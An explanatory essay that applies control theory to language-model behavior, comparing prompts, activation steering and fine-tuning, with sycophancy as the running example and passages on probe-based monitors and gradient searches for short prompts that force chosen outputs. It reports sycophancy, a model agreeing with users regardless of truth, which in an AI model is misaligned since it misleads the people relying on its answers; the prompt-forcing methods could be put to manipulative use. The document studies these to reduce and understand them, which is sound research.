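# Where in a Neural Network Should Behavioral Control Be Applied: Prompts, Activations or Weights

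## What are the three places where a model's behavior can be changed?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, then train it on example conversations and people's ratings until it works as an assistant. The resulting model seldom behaves exactly as intended. It may flatter its users or refuse harmless requests, and someone then has to correct that behavior without making the model worse in other ways.

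A model's behavior can be changed through its input, its activations or its weights. Prompting only adds text to the input. Activation steering changes the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it runs. Fine-tuning trains the network further to change its weights, the stored numbers that training produced.

Control engineers, who design things like autopilots and thermostats, face a similar choice. They call the part through which a controller acts on a system an actuator, and they have methods for deciding where to put one. Some of that reasoning carries over to language models, but how much depends on what happens inside the network.

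### From one token to the next

Most current language models are transformers. Suppose a user tells one that people should eat only dessert at every meal, and asks what it thinks. Software first splits the message into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned during training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that layers use to pass information to each other, and that does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

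Now follow the last token of the message, the question mark. In each layer its vector passes through two components. Attention copies information from the vectors at earlier positions into this one, so that the vector at the question mark comes to carry something about dessert and about the user having offered an opinion. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms that single vector without looking at the others. Both components add their results to the stream. If h is the vector entering a layer, then

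m = h + attention(h, earlier positions)

h_next = m + MLP(m)

and h_next goes on to the layer above. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts the scores into probabilities, the software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process starts again for the token after that.

Elhage and colleagues point out that layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it, so information stays there until a later layer removes it. A vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer is therefore available to all the layers above. Attention lets every position draw on the positions before it, so an instruction at the start of a conversation can affect a much later reply.

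### Making an assistant less sycophantic

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with what a user believes, whether or not the user is right. Training often causes it. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) write in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that people who rate answers often prefer an agreeable one to a correct one, so the reward comes to favor agreement. Sycophancy is a good running example because researchers have tried to change it through prompts, activations and weights. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried all three in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, using chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Those models are old now, so the numbers below are more useful for understanding how the methods work than for predicting what a current model would do.

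The easiest way to try to change a model's behavior is to add an instruction to its prompt. Chat models accept a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message. Panickssery and colleagues used "You think for yourself and are always truthful." and tested a 13-billion-parameter model on 50 multiple-choice questions. The average probability of the sycophantic answer fell only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, though they acknowledge that a better prompt might have done more. According to Mytsyk and colleagues' survey of the field, rewriting the user's assertion as a neutral question works better than telling the model to stop being sycophantic.

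Steering takes more preparation. The researchers started with 1,000 questions, each with a sycophantic answer and an honest one. They ran every question through the model twice, once with each answer letter attached, and recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer at the position of the letter. The steering vector is the mean of the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, sycophantic answer) − h(question, honest answer)]

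where N is the number of questions. The two versions of a question share everything except the answer letter, so topic and wording cancel, and averaging over many questions removes much of the remaining noise. In a made-up model with only two numbers per position, if the sycophantic versions averaged (3, 1) and the honest ones (1, 2), the vector would be (2, −1).

While the model writes its reply, the experimenter replaces the stream at that layer with

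h′ = h + αv

at every position after the user's message. The number α is the steering strength. A positive value pushes toward agreement and a negative one away from it. At layer 13, with α = −1, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.63 to 0.56, and adding the system prompt on top brought it to 0.55. Oddly, α = +1 lowered the score too, to 0.60, so on this test the vector was hardly a clean dial. The effect is plainer in free text. Asked the dessert question, the 7-billion-parameter model called the diet a great idea at α = 2 and declined to recommend it at α = −2.

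No formula gives the steering strength α, so researchers have to find it by experiment. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two larger open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, near the middle of their layers. They tried a range of strengths on half of their questions and tested the chosen value on the other half, with some overlap between repeated runs. For a sycophancy vector of length one, the chosen strength was −2,000 on Gemma and −200 on Qwen, whose activations at that layer are smaller. On Gemma this cut the rate of sycophantic answers by 8.9 percentage points, from 59.7%. Too much steering can make the output incoherent. At a strength of 500, one of the vectors they tried on Qwen produced an endless loop of "the truth that is the truth." They also added random vectors of the same size as a control, which more steering papers should do. On Qwen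 these also reduced sycophancy on average, so part of the apparent effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

Before *Activation Addition* (2023), researchers had searched for useful vectors with gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues instead subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "Hate" from "Love". Their main test model was GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers per position. With a "weddings" vector, the model mentioned weddings in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. They called this contrastive activation addition, and Kelkar and colleagues describe it as the standard method for steering sycophancy.

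Fine-tuning changes the weights. In its simplest form, training presents an example, measures how improbable the model made the desired answer, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. Panickssery and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the honest answers to the same kind of multiple-choice question. On held-out questions, the probability of the sycophantic answer dropped from 0.69 to 0.29, compared with 0.54 under steering at α = −1. When GPT-4 graded replies to open-ended questions for sycophancy out of ten, the fine-tuned model scored 0.58, the same as the original, while steering lowered the original's score to 0.26. Apparently the training made the model less sycophantic on multiple-choice questions but not in open-ended replies. This evidence is limited, since the researchers had not tuned their training settings and all of the GPT-4 grades are near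 the bottom of the scale.

Later fine-tuning has done better. Mytsyk and colleagues sample a group of answers to each question, have the model predict how common each answer will be, and reward answers that turn out more common than predicted, so no one has to supply the correct answers. On their true/false benchmark, the share of answers that flipped under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

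Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to fine-tune a model with fewer resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA in place of W. The thin matrices hold far fewer numbers than W. For GPT-3, this reduced the storage needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Adding BA to W after training lets the model run no slower than before. The AI company Thinking Machines found in *LoRA Without Regret* that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

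### Who can use which

| | Prompting | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input text | The residual stream at chosen layers | The weight matrices |
| Access needed | Text in, text out | The running model's internals | The weights |
| When the change happens | Before the reply starts | During the reply, token by token | Before anyone uses the model |
| How to push harder | Rewrite the text | Raise α | Train longer or on more data |

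Anyone who can type to a model can prompt it. Steering requires software that can read and change the residual stream while the model runs. Turner and colleagues note that customers who can only exchange text with a company's server through an API cannot do this. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights and hardware to train on, though small models need only modest hardware. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports anti-sycophancy LoRA runs of 30 to 60 minutes on a single GPU for models of roughly 2 and 7 billion parameters.

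Outside researchers therefore study steering on models whose weights are public. Most of the experiments used models of up to about 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest systems, and the results may not hold in those larger systems.

### The model as a system to control

To treat behavior change as a control problem, one has to define the system, its state, the measured output and the actuator, which is where one acts. The natural choice of system is the model with its weights held fixed. Its state is everything computed so far that can affect what comes next, namely the text and the vectors at every layer and position. The measured output depends on the behavior. For sycophancy, it could be the share of answers that flip under pressure or, as in Kelkar et al., the log-probability of the agreeable answer minus that of the honest one. The actuator is the prompt, the activations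 at some layer, or the weights.

Steering best fits the picture of control as an input to a fixed system. It adds a term αv to the model's activations, and its strength can be varied smoothly. The effect spreads through the remaining layers for the current token and, through attention, to later tokens. A prompt is also an input, but it comes in whole words, so an instruction can't be multiplied by 1.3. Fine-tuning fits worst because it replaces the system with a slightly different one, which is closer to rebuilding an aircraft than to moving its flaps. Any attempt to compare all three on a single scale has to account for this difference.

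A fixed steering vector also takes no account of what the model is already doing. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this among the main limitations of contrastive activation addition: the push is the same whether the behavior is strongly present or absent. Engineers call such control open-loop. A thermostat, which measures the temperature and responds to it, is closed-loop, and Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MONICA*, built something like a thermostat for sycophancy. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a concept from a layer's activations, to score a model's reasoning for sycophancy between 0 and 1 as it unfolds. When the highest score passes a threshold, their system resets the steering strength to

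α = α_min + (α_max − α_min) × (average score over the monitored layers)

and applies it to the text that follows. The aim is to push hard only at the steps that need it, because a constant strong push degrades the reasoning.

### Reach, effort and spillover

The best place to intervene depends partly on which behaviors can be changed from each place. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) took copies of a model saved at successive points in its training and tried to steer each one to produce angry text. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then its effect rose sharply. For a stretch of training before that point, a prompt could make the model express anger but a steering vector could not.

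Effort is the size of the intervention needed to produce a given change. For steering, the obvious measure is α, but its raw values are of little use for comparing effort across models or across layers of one model. The strengths of 2,000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen show the problem across models. A sentence of instructions has no obvious unit of effort.

An intervention can also spill over into behavior it was not meant to change. Panickssery and colleagues tested their 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.58. They regard the effects on MMLU as insignificant, but the drop is nearly as large as the drop in sycophancy produced at the same strength.

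Weight changes can spill over in ways that are harder to trace. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, put it through preference training, which uses pairs of replies with one marked as better. Most of the pairs matched a reply from a strong model with one from a weak model and had no apparent sycophantic signal, but the training still made OLMo 3 significantly more sycophantic. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search for the cause that used probes and language models as judges but found very little. Removing 30,000 of the pairs that a probe had flagged reduced the sycophancy only slightly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes that this kind of result occurs because the training passes on undesirable behaviors from the models that wrote the replies, even when the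 replies look neutral.

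## What does control engineering say about where to put an actuator?

Reach, effort and spillover have exact meanings for linear systems, which control engineers understand best. In these systems, the effects of separate pushes add up, and doubling a push doubles its effect. A language model responds roughly linearly to small changes in its activations, so linear theory is a reasonable place to start, even though the model as a whole isn't linear.

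### What an actuator can reach

Let x(k) be the state of a system at step k, written as a list of n numbers. Left alone, the system multiplies this list by a matrix A at every step. A controller adds an input u(k):

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

The matrix A describes how the system behaves, and B describes which parts of the state the actuators touch. Each actuator contributes one column to B, so deciding where to put an actuator means choosing a column. (A, B and, further on, W are the customary letters in control theory. They have nothing to do with the LoRA matrices of the same names.)

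An actuator's position determines which modes of a system it can affect. Modes are patterns that keep their shape while the system runs, and engineers often use them to describe the state. Mathematically, a mode is an eigenvector of A, so the system multiplies it by a fixed number at each step. A guitar string, for example, vibrates in a mixture of modes, which are the fundamental note and its overtones. The midpoint of the string stays still in the first overtone, so no push there, however strong, can start that overtone.

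Suppose the system starts at zero. After one step the state is Bu(0), and after two steps it is ABu(0) + Bu(1). Each further step adds another power of A, so the controller can reach every state if and only if the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(n−1)B]

has rank n, meaning that its columns span all n dimensions. This is the controllability condition of Rudolf Kalman, who introduced the idea in 1960. Starting somewhere other than zero only shifts the target, so the same test covers every starting state.

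### What it costs to get there

Kalman's condition is either met or not, and a system that meets it can still be impractical to control. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) describes a chain of nodes in which each node passes half its value to the next, with one actuator on the first node. The chain meets the condition, so in principle the controller can set any node to any value. But the actuator's input halves at every link, so setting the tenth node to 1 takes an input of 512. The effort, which is the input squared, is 262,144, and it quadruples with each further node.

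The controllability Gramian measures this kind of difficulty. For a controller with N steps to reach its target, it is the n-by-n matrix

W = Σ A^τ B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)^τ, summed over τ = 0, 1, …, N−1

where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. Each term covers an input that has τ steps left in which to spread through the system. W is large in the directions that inputs move easily and small in the directions that they barely move. The least effort that takes the system from zero to a target x_f is

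effort = x_fᵀ W⁻¹ x_f

For a chain of three nodes, W has 1, 1/4 and 1/16 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Setting only the first, second or third node to 1, with the others at 0, therefore takes an input energy of at least 1, 4 or 16, respectively. In general, the target of length one that is hardest to reach requires an energy of 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of W.

The input that achieves the minimum is

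u(t) = Bᵀ (Aᵀ)^(N−t−1) W⁻¹ x_f

Multiplying by powers of Aᵀ traces the target backwards through the system to find how much an input at time t would contribute to it. The controller then applies input in proportion to that contribution, so it applies the most where input has the most effect and a little wherever input helps at all.

Adding actuators can help far more than strengthening the existing ones. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that, in stable networks with symmetric connections, the worst-case control effort grows exponentially with network size if the number of actuators stays the same. If the actuators make up a fixed fraction of the nodes, some networks need no more effort as they grow. These results concern reaching every possible state, which in a language model would mean setting thousands of activations to exact values. Someone steering a model usually wants to change only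 one or two measured quantities.

### Choosing among many sites

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 sites out of 100, so engineers need something better than trying them all. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, looked for ways of scoring a placement that would make the search manageable. Several of their scores have diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. If f(S) is the score of a set of sites S, and S is part of a larger set S′, then for any site a outside both

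f(S plus a) − f(S) ≥ f(S′ plus a) − f(S′)

For some scores, a new actuator adds less when more are already in place. If adding a site also never lowers the score, a greedy method works well. It picks the best single site, then the site that adds most to it, and so on. The resulting gain is at most 37% below the best possible gain, and often much closer to it. Two scores with these diminishing returns are the number of dimensions that the actuators can reach and the logarithm of the volume of states that they can reach with one unit of effort.

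The trace of the Gramian, the sum of its diagonal entries, is an even easier score to use. The Gramian of a set of actuators is the sum of their separate Gramians, so each site adds the same amount to the trace regardless of the others. The engineer can therefore rank the sites individually and take the top ten. But the trace can be large even when the actuators barely reach some directions, or don't reach them at all. Pasqualetti and colleagues found that maximizing the trace often gives a poor choice of sites when the worst-case effort matters.

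Summers and colleagues also believed they had proved diminishing returns for the average effort of reaching a random target. Olshevsky (2016), in *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy*, found a mistake in the proof. It relied on the claim that if one matrix is larger than another, its square is larger too, which is true of positive numbers but not always of matrices. In Olshevsky's counterexample, adding a certain pair of actuators saves 0.003449 units of effort when two others are already in place, but 0.003509 when a third is there too. The difference is under 2%, so greedy selection may well remain a decent rule of thumb for average effort, but it doesn't come with the 37% guarantee.

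### Disturbing what the model of the system leaves out

The theory of spillover comes from work on controlling large, flexible structures. In *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis*, Balas (1981) studied a proposed NASA satellite that would collect solar power and beam it to Earth. Such structures might be up to 100 kilometers across, and so light that they would bend and vibrate easily. In theory they have infinitely many modes of vibration, but the onboard computer can track only a few, because a larger model takes longer to compute and a late command can make the vibration worse. Balas calls the modes left out of the controller's model "residual modes".

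A sensor on the structure picks up the movement of every mode at that point, including the residual modes, which the controller's model leaves out. This contamination of the sensor's readings is called observation spillover. An actuator's force also excites every mode, and its effect on the residual modes is called control spillover. When both occur, the controller forms a feedback loop with the residual modes, and their vibrations can grow until the structure is out of control. In a simulation of a beam, one actuator and one sensor controlled three modes quite effectively but destabilized a fourth. After a filter removed the fourth mode from the sensor's signal, the remaining control spillover had a negligible effect.

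A fixed steering vector has no sensor, so the only spillover it can cause is control spillover, in which it excites internal directions other than the intended one. These side effects do not feed back into the steering. Steering that depends on a probe, like the thermostat-style system for sycophancy, adds a sensor and closes the feedback loop. If a sycophancy probe also responded to politeness, and the steering vector also changed politeness, the controller would be reacting partly to its own side effects. The resulting error could grow across only a few dozen layers in a single pass, but it would have more room to grow over a reply of several hundred tokens. This is an argument by analogy, but it is a good reason to check what else a probe responds to before connecting it to a steering vector.

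### Treating depth as time

To apply any of this to a transformer, one can let the layers play the part of time steps. Follow the residual stream at the last token. If z_k is the vector entering layer k and φ_k is everything the layer does to it, then steering gives

z_{k+1} = φ_k(z_k) + u_k

where u_k is the vector that the experimenter adds. Now compare this with an unsteered run on the same text. If δz_k is the difference between the steered and unsteered vectors, and is small, then

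δz_{k+1} ≈ A_k δz_k + u_k

Here A_k is the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each of the layer's outputs changes per unit change in each input. Because layers add to the residual stream, A_k is the identity matrix plus a correction. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) use this linear model to plan their interventions in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*.

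The comparison with time has some mathematical basis. Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, start from the fact that a layer of the form "old value plus a small update" is one step of Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate a differential equation. The main difference from the textbook system is that A changes from layer to layer. The Gramian still applies, with products of successive Jacobians replacing powers of A.

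In the equation for δz_{k+1}, B is implicitly the identity matrix, because the experimenter may add any vector. The identity matrix has full rank, so Kalman's condition holds after a single step. In the made-up model with two numbers per position, for example, if the stream holds (3, 1) and the experimenter would prefer (1, 2), adding (−2, 1) produces that state at an effort of 4 + 1 = 5. The same method works at every layer of every transformer, including one with random weights. The state at any layer is therefore trivially controllable, so controllability cannot help anyone choose between layers. Layers differ in how large a push it takes to get a given change in behavior, and in what else that push changes.

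Most steering is more restricted than this, since the experimenter fixes a direction v_k at each layer and varies only its strength α_k. In a model with 40 layers and 5,000 numbers per position, the 40 strengths can reach at most 40 of the 5,000 dimensions at the final layer, so Kalman's condition fails. This hardly matters if the goal is to move a single number y, such as a sycophancy score, because it is enough for steering at one layer to affect y.

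Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, work out that effect layer by layer. They take the steering direction at layer k, multiply it by the Jacobians it has to pass through, and read off the change in y. The result is the gain g_k, the change in y per unit of steering strength at that layer. In a linear model the gains add up:

change in y = g₁α₁ + g₂α₂ + … + g_Lα_L

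With effort defined as the sum of the squared strengths, the cheapest way to produce a change Δ is to make each strength proportional to its gain:

α_k = Δ g_k / (g₁² + … + g_L²), at an effort of Δ² / (g₁² + … + g_L²)

This is the minimum-energy formula again, but the target is now one number, so the Gramian is also one number, the sum of the squared gains.

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applied Gramians differently, to toy neural networks with two hidden layers. The control input is the network's own input, which makes the method closer to prompting than to steering. The state is all the hidden neurons at once, with no steps in between. This amounts to setting A to zero, which reduces the Gramian to BBᵀ, whose diagonal entries are the neurons' squared sensitivities to the input. For the most sensitive neuron in one network, this entry fell from 0.470 to 0.110 when Moon moved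 the input into a range where the activation functions flatten out. So the same network can be easier or harder to control depending on its input.

Setting A to zero, however, leaves out indirect effects. Moon's companion measure of how strongly each neuron affects the output is therefore zero for the whole first hidden layer, which affects the output only through the second. Those indirect effects are what matter when choosing a layer to steer, so Islam and Bhadani's step-by-step picture is more useful here. Moon leaves transformers to future work.

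### An example with three layers

Suppose a model can be steered at three layers, with gains on the target behavior of g = (1, 2, 2). Steering also has an unwanted side effect, with gains of s = (0, 1, 3). The experimenter wants to shift the target behavior by 6.

| Schedule | Strengths at layers 1, 2, 3 | Effort | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 only | 6, 0, 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Layer 2 only | 0, 3, 0 | 9 | 3 |
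| Layer 3 only | 0, 0, 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Equal strengths | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 4.32 | 4.8 |
| Least effort | 0.67, 1.33, 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Least effort with a side effect of 3 | 1.38, 1.96, 0.35 | 5.88 | 3 |
| Least effort with no side effect | 2.31, 2.77, −0.92 | 13.85 | 0 |

Layers 2 and 3 have the same gain, so they require the same effort, but layer 3 causes three times the side effect. Someone who tested each layer and recorded only the target behavior would miss this difference.

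Spreading the push over several layers takes much less effort, because effort grows with the square of the strength. Three pushes of 1.2 take a total effort of 4.32, less than half the 9 needed for one push of 3. The least-effort schedule lowers this only slightly, to 4, and its side effect is a bit worse because it moves some of the push from layer 1 to layer 3. The schedule would save more effort if the gains differed more between layers.

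To get rid of the side effect altogether, take the target gains and subtract the part that points along the side-effect gains:

g − (g·s / s·s) s = (1, 2, 2) − 0.8 × (0, 1, 3) = (1, 1.2, −0.4)

Scaling this up until the target moves by 6 gives the last row of the table. The strength at layer 3 is negative, so the schedule pushes the target slightly the wrong way there to cancel the side effect from layer 2. The full schedule takes 13.85, more than three times the minimum but far less than the 36 needed to avoid the side effect using layer 1 alone.

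There are also cheaper compromises. If the experimenter will accept a side effect of size c, the least effort is

(360 − 96c + 9c²) / 26

The schedule that takes the least effort, 4, has a side effect of 5.33. Halving the side effect to 2.67 raises the effort to 6.46, and eliminating it raises the effort to 13.85. In this example, it would make sense to remove most of the side effect and then consider whether removing the rest is worth the extra effort.

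In this example, with one target and no concern for side effects, the effort depends only on the sum of the squared gains. Ranking the layers by gain therefore gives the best set of any size, and neither the greedy method nor Olshevsky's correction to it is needed. This ranking fails when side effects matter because it doesn't account for them. If the experimenter may steer at only two layers, layers 2 and 3 require the least effort, 4.5, but have a side effect of 6. Steering at layers 1 and 2 instead raises the effort to 7.2 and reduces the side effect to 2.4.

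All of this assumes that a unit of strength means the same thing at every layer. Skifstad and colleagues point out that typical activation size varies between layers. Suppose the stream at layer 3 is twice as long as at the other two, and the experimenter measures each push as a fraction of the stream's length. The gain at layer 3 then doubles from 2 to 4, and using layer 3 alone takes an effort of 2.25 instead of 9, even though only the unit has changed. Any claim that one layer needs less effort than another therefore needs a definition of effort, and measured gain profiles are hard to compare without one.

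Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, comes closest to treating steering as a full actuator-placement problem. A candidate actuator is a place in the model (a layer, a component and a token position) and a direction to push in. Zhang looks for a small set of these that keeps within limits on the error in reaching the target, the change in behavior on unrelated prompts, and the total size of the push. The procedure chooses sites greedily using a linear approximation like the one above, then recalculates all the strengths together and tests the result in the real model. One version repeatedly adds the site that best matches the remaining error, while the other favors sites that help with prompts where the sites chosen so far haven't done enough. Zhang's experiments are exploratory, but the formulation is good because it limits side effects from the start.

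### Where the analogy breaks down

Prompts fit this framework badly, partly because they come in whole words. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways in which a prompted model differs from the systems in control textbooks. Its state, the text so far, gets longer at every step. Each new token comes from either the controller or the model, whereas in an ordinary system the input and the system's own behavior shape the state at the same time. The effects of two prompts also don't add up, so a prompt has no gain in the sense of the three-layer example. Bhargava and colleagues instead limit the number of tokens in the prompt. Token count is a sensible measure of control effort, but it provides no way to convert ten tokens into an equivalent steering strength.

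The main worry with steering is that real layers are nonlinear. A Jacobian describes a layer's response to small changes around one particular input, so a plan based on it may not suit another input. Skifstad and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B. At each layer, they compared the Jacobians from 50 inputs and scored, from 0 to 1, how much their directions of strongest effect overlapped. For unrelated inputs, the overlap reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle ones, where even prompts about the same concept scored only around 0.5. Researchers often steer near the middle, as Kelkar and colleagues did for sycophancy, so they often work where a linear plan carries over least well from one prompt to another.

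Skifstad and colleagues still consider the approximation good enough to use. Their method calculates its plan once, then measures how far the activations are from their targets at every layer and corrects the difference. This feedback makes up for some of the error in the linear model, as it does in an aircraft. With feedback, the share of toxic continuations from Gemma-2-2B fell from 4.16% to 0.18%.

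Large pushes are a separate problem for linear models. In a linear system, reversing a push reverses its effect, but the sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues lowered the score at both α = 1 and α = −1, which no linear model can reproduce. Islam and Bhadani warn more generally that a full-rank Gramian guarantees control only near the path used to calculate it. A nonlinear system may have several stable regions, and getting from one to another may mean crossing an unstable one. They tested this on an electrical circuit with two state variables, which doesn't show how often it happens in language models. Zhang and Nettasinghe and Joseph sensibly plan with the linear model and then test the plan in the full model.

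The depth-as-time picture also covers only one token, but a model's output becomes part of its next input. Nettasinghe and Joseph hold the vectors at all earlier positions fixed. Skifstad and colleagues ignore the feedback from output to input when they plan, and apply the same controller again for each new token. They suggest that a fuller version could treat the randomness in choosing tokens as a disturbance, much as an autopilot treats gusts of wind. Unlike a gust, though, a chosen token stays and affects what follows. If steering makes a model begin its reply about the all-dessert diet with "Unfortunately", that word makes a critical answer more likely even if the steering stops immediately. Measuring only one token can therefore understate both the gain and the side effects over a whole reply.

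Fine-tuning changes A itself, which the theory so far has treated as given. For very small weight changes this matters less than one might expect. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026), which is about training methods, writes the effect of a small weight change δθ_i at layer i as

δx_{i+1} = A_i δx_i + B_i δθ_i

where δx_i is the resulting change in the activations entering that layer. This has the same form as the equation for steering, with the weight change as the input. The difference is in B_i, which depends on the activations that each example produces, while δθ_i has to be the same for all examples. A small weight change therefore acts like a push that varies with the text, but nobody can adjust it separately for each text. After a larger change the Jacobians themselves are different, and anyone who also steers the model has to measure the gains again.

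## How much of a model's behavior can each kind of control reach?

Gains and control effort matter only if an intervention can produce the desired behavior at all, and the claim that it can may mean three things. The weakest is that some prompt, steering vector or weight change produces the output. A stronger one is that someone can find that intervention with the time and access they have. The strongest is that an intervention can produce the output from every starting context, whatever the user has already typed. A company that wants its assistant to stop praising all-dessert diets needs an intervention that it can find and that works in every conversation, but much of the theory deals only with whether one exists.

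### Measuring what prompts can reach

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, adapted the engineers' definitions so that they could measure them on a chatbot. They treat a conversation as a control system. It starts from some opening text x₀, each user message is a control input u, and a scoring function turns each reply into a number y, such as its length or formality. The reachable set after t turns is

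R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, u_{t−1} from U give y_t = y }

where U is the set of messages the user may send. The system is controllable on a set of scores if, after some number of turns, the user can reach every score in that set from every opening.

This standard is strict, so the researchers also define a looser one. In their example, a user asks for sentences of various lengths, starting from one of four openings. The user can reach each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from three of the openings, though not always the same three. No length is reachable from all four openings, so none counts as controllable under the strict standard. If the definition lets a quarter of the openings fail, all four lengths count.

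Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues draw prompts at random. They divide the scores into N bins and ignore any bin that a random prompt hits with probability below p. If a prompt hits a bin with probability p, then m independent prompts all miss it with probability (1−p)^m. The chance of missing any of the N bins is therefore at most N(1−p)^m, and keeping this below δ takes

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1−p)

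samples, with N as a minimum. For ten bins, with p and δ both at 0.05, 104 conversations are enough. If none of them lands in a certain bin, one can be 95% confident that prompts of this kind land there less than 5% of the time. To estimate controllability, the researchers repeat the procedure from many openings and keep only the scores that they reached from all of them.

The guarantee requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it holds only for the prompt distribution, openings and scoring function that the researchers chose. A prompt of a kind they never sampled might easily reach a bin that the estimate leaves out.

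In their main experiment, they asked three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories with a given formality between 0 and 100%. A separate neural network scored each story. If the score was off, they told the model in the next message whether the story was too formal or not formal enough, and gave both the requested and the actual score. They counted a formality level as controllable if they could get within 10 percentage points of it from at least 90% of openings.

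Without examples in the first message, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, and all leaned formal. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. The researchers had verified that some input produces the requested values, so the failures were due more to the prompts than to limits on what the models can write.

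The models also overshot their targets, even though they received feedback on exactly how far off they were. In one conversation, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for a formality of 96.31% and got 99.72%. After feedback that this was too formal, the model wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once." It then changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and then back to "at once". The score never fell below 99.62%.

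A model covers the whole range if each level comes up in response to some request, even a request for a different level. It can therefore cover the range without doing what the user asks. Two image generators in the same study, FLUX-s and SDXL, covered the full range of color saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so asking for a particular level did little to produce it.

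Larger models did only somewhat better on formality. Among Qwen models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested without examples, coverage rose steadily with size, but the accuracy of the replies mostly stopped improving at about 4 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for replies of random formality. With five examples, the 4-billion-parameter model had a median error of only 0.09, so the examples apparently helped more than the extra parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the strongest current models may well do better.

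Results on one task are also a poor predictor of results on another. Gemma3-4B was fully controllable on formality, but not when simply asked for an odd or an even number.

### Finding the right prompt

Random sampling is a weak way to find a prompt. Bhargava and colleagues used search algorithms instead. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, picked a target token for each, and looked for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the most likely next token. They built up very short prompts greedily and used gradients to decide which tokens to swap in longer ones.

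The search succeeded more than 97% of the time on all three models, the largest of which had 40 billion parameters, when the target was the article's actual next token. In a smaller test, it succeeded at least 85% of the time when the targets were the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability. On Falcon-7B, it succeeded 46% of the time for targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

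These percentages are lower bounds on what prompts can reach, because a failed search doesn't prove that an output is unreachable. They also cover only a single output token rather than a whole reply. The gradient method needs access to the weights.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a prompt can change the output of a single attention layer. Without a prompt, that output may have a component at right angles to the target output, which the prompt must cancel. A prompt of k tokens can cancel at most kγ of it, where γ depends on the layer's weights, the text already there and the largest embedding allowed. If the component is larger than kγ, no prompt of k tokens reaches the target. The limit therefore rules out fewer targets as the prompt gets longer.

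Determining whether a suitable prompt exists may be very hard. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that this problem is NP-complete, even for a single question with a single required answer. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. The proof uses transformers specially built to encode logic puzzles, and the problem may be much easier for ordinary models, as the success rates on Wikipedia text suggest. Still, the result is a reason to treat a failure to find a prompt as weak evidence that none exists.

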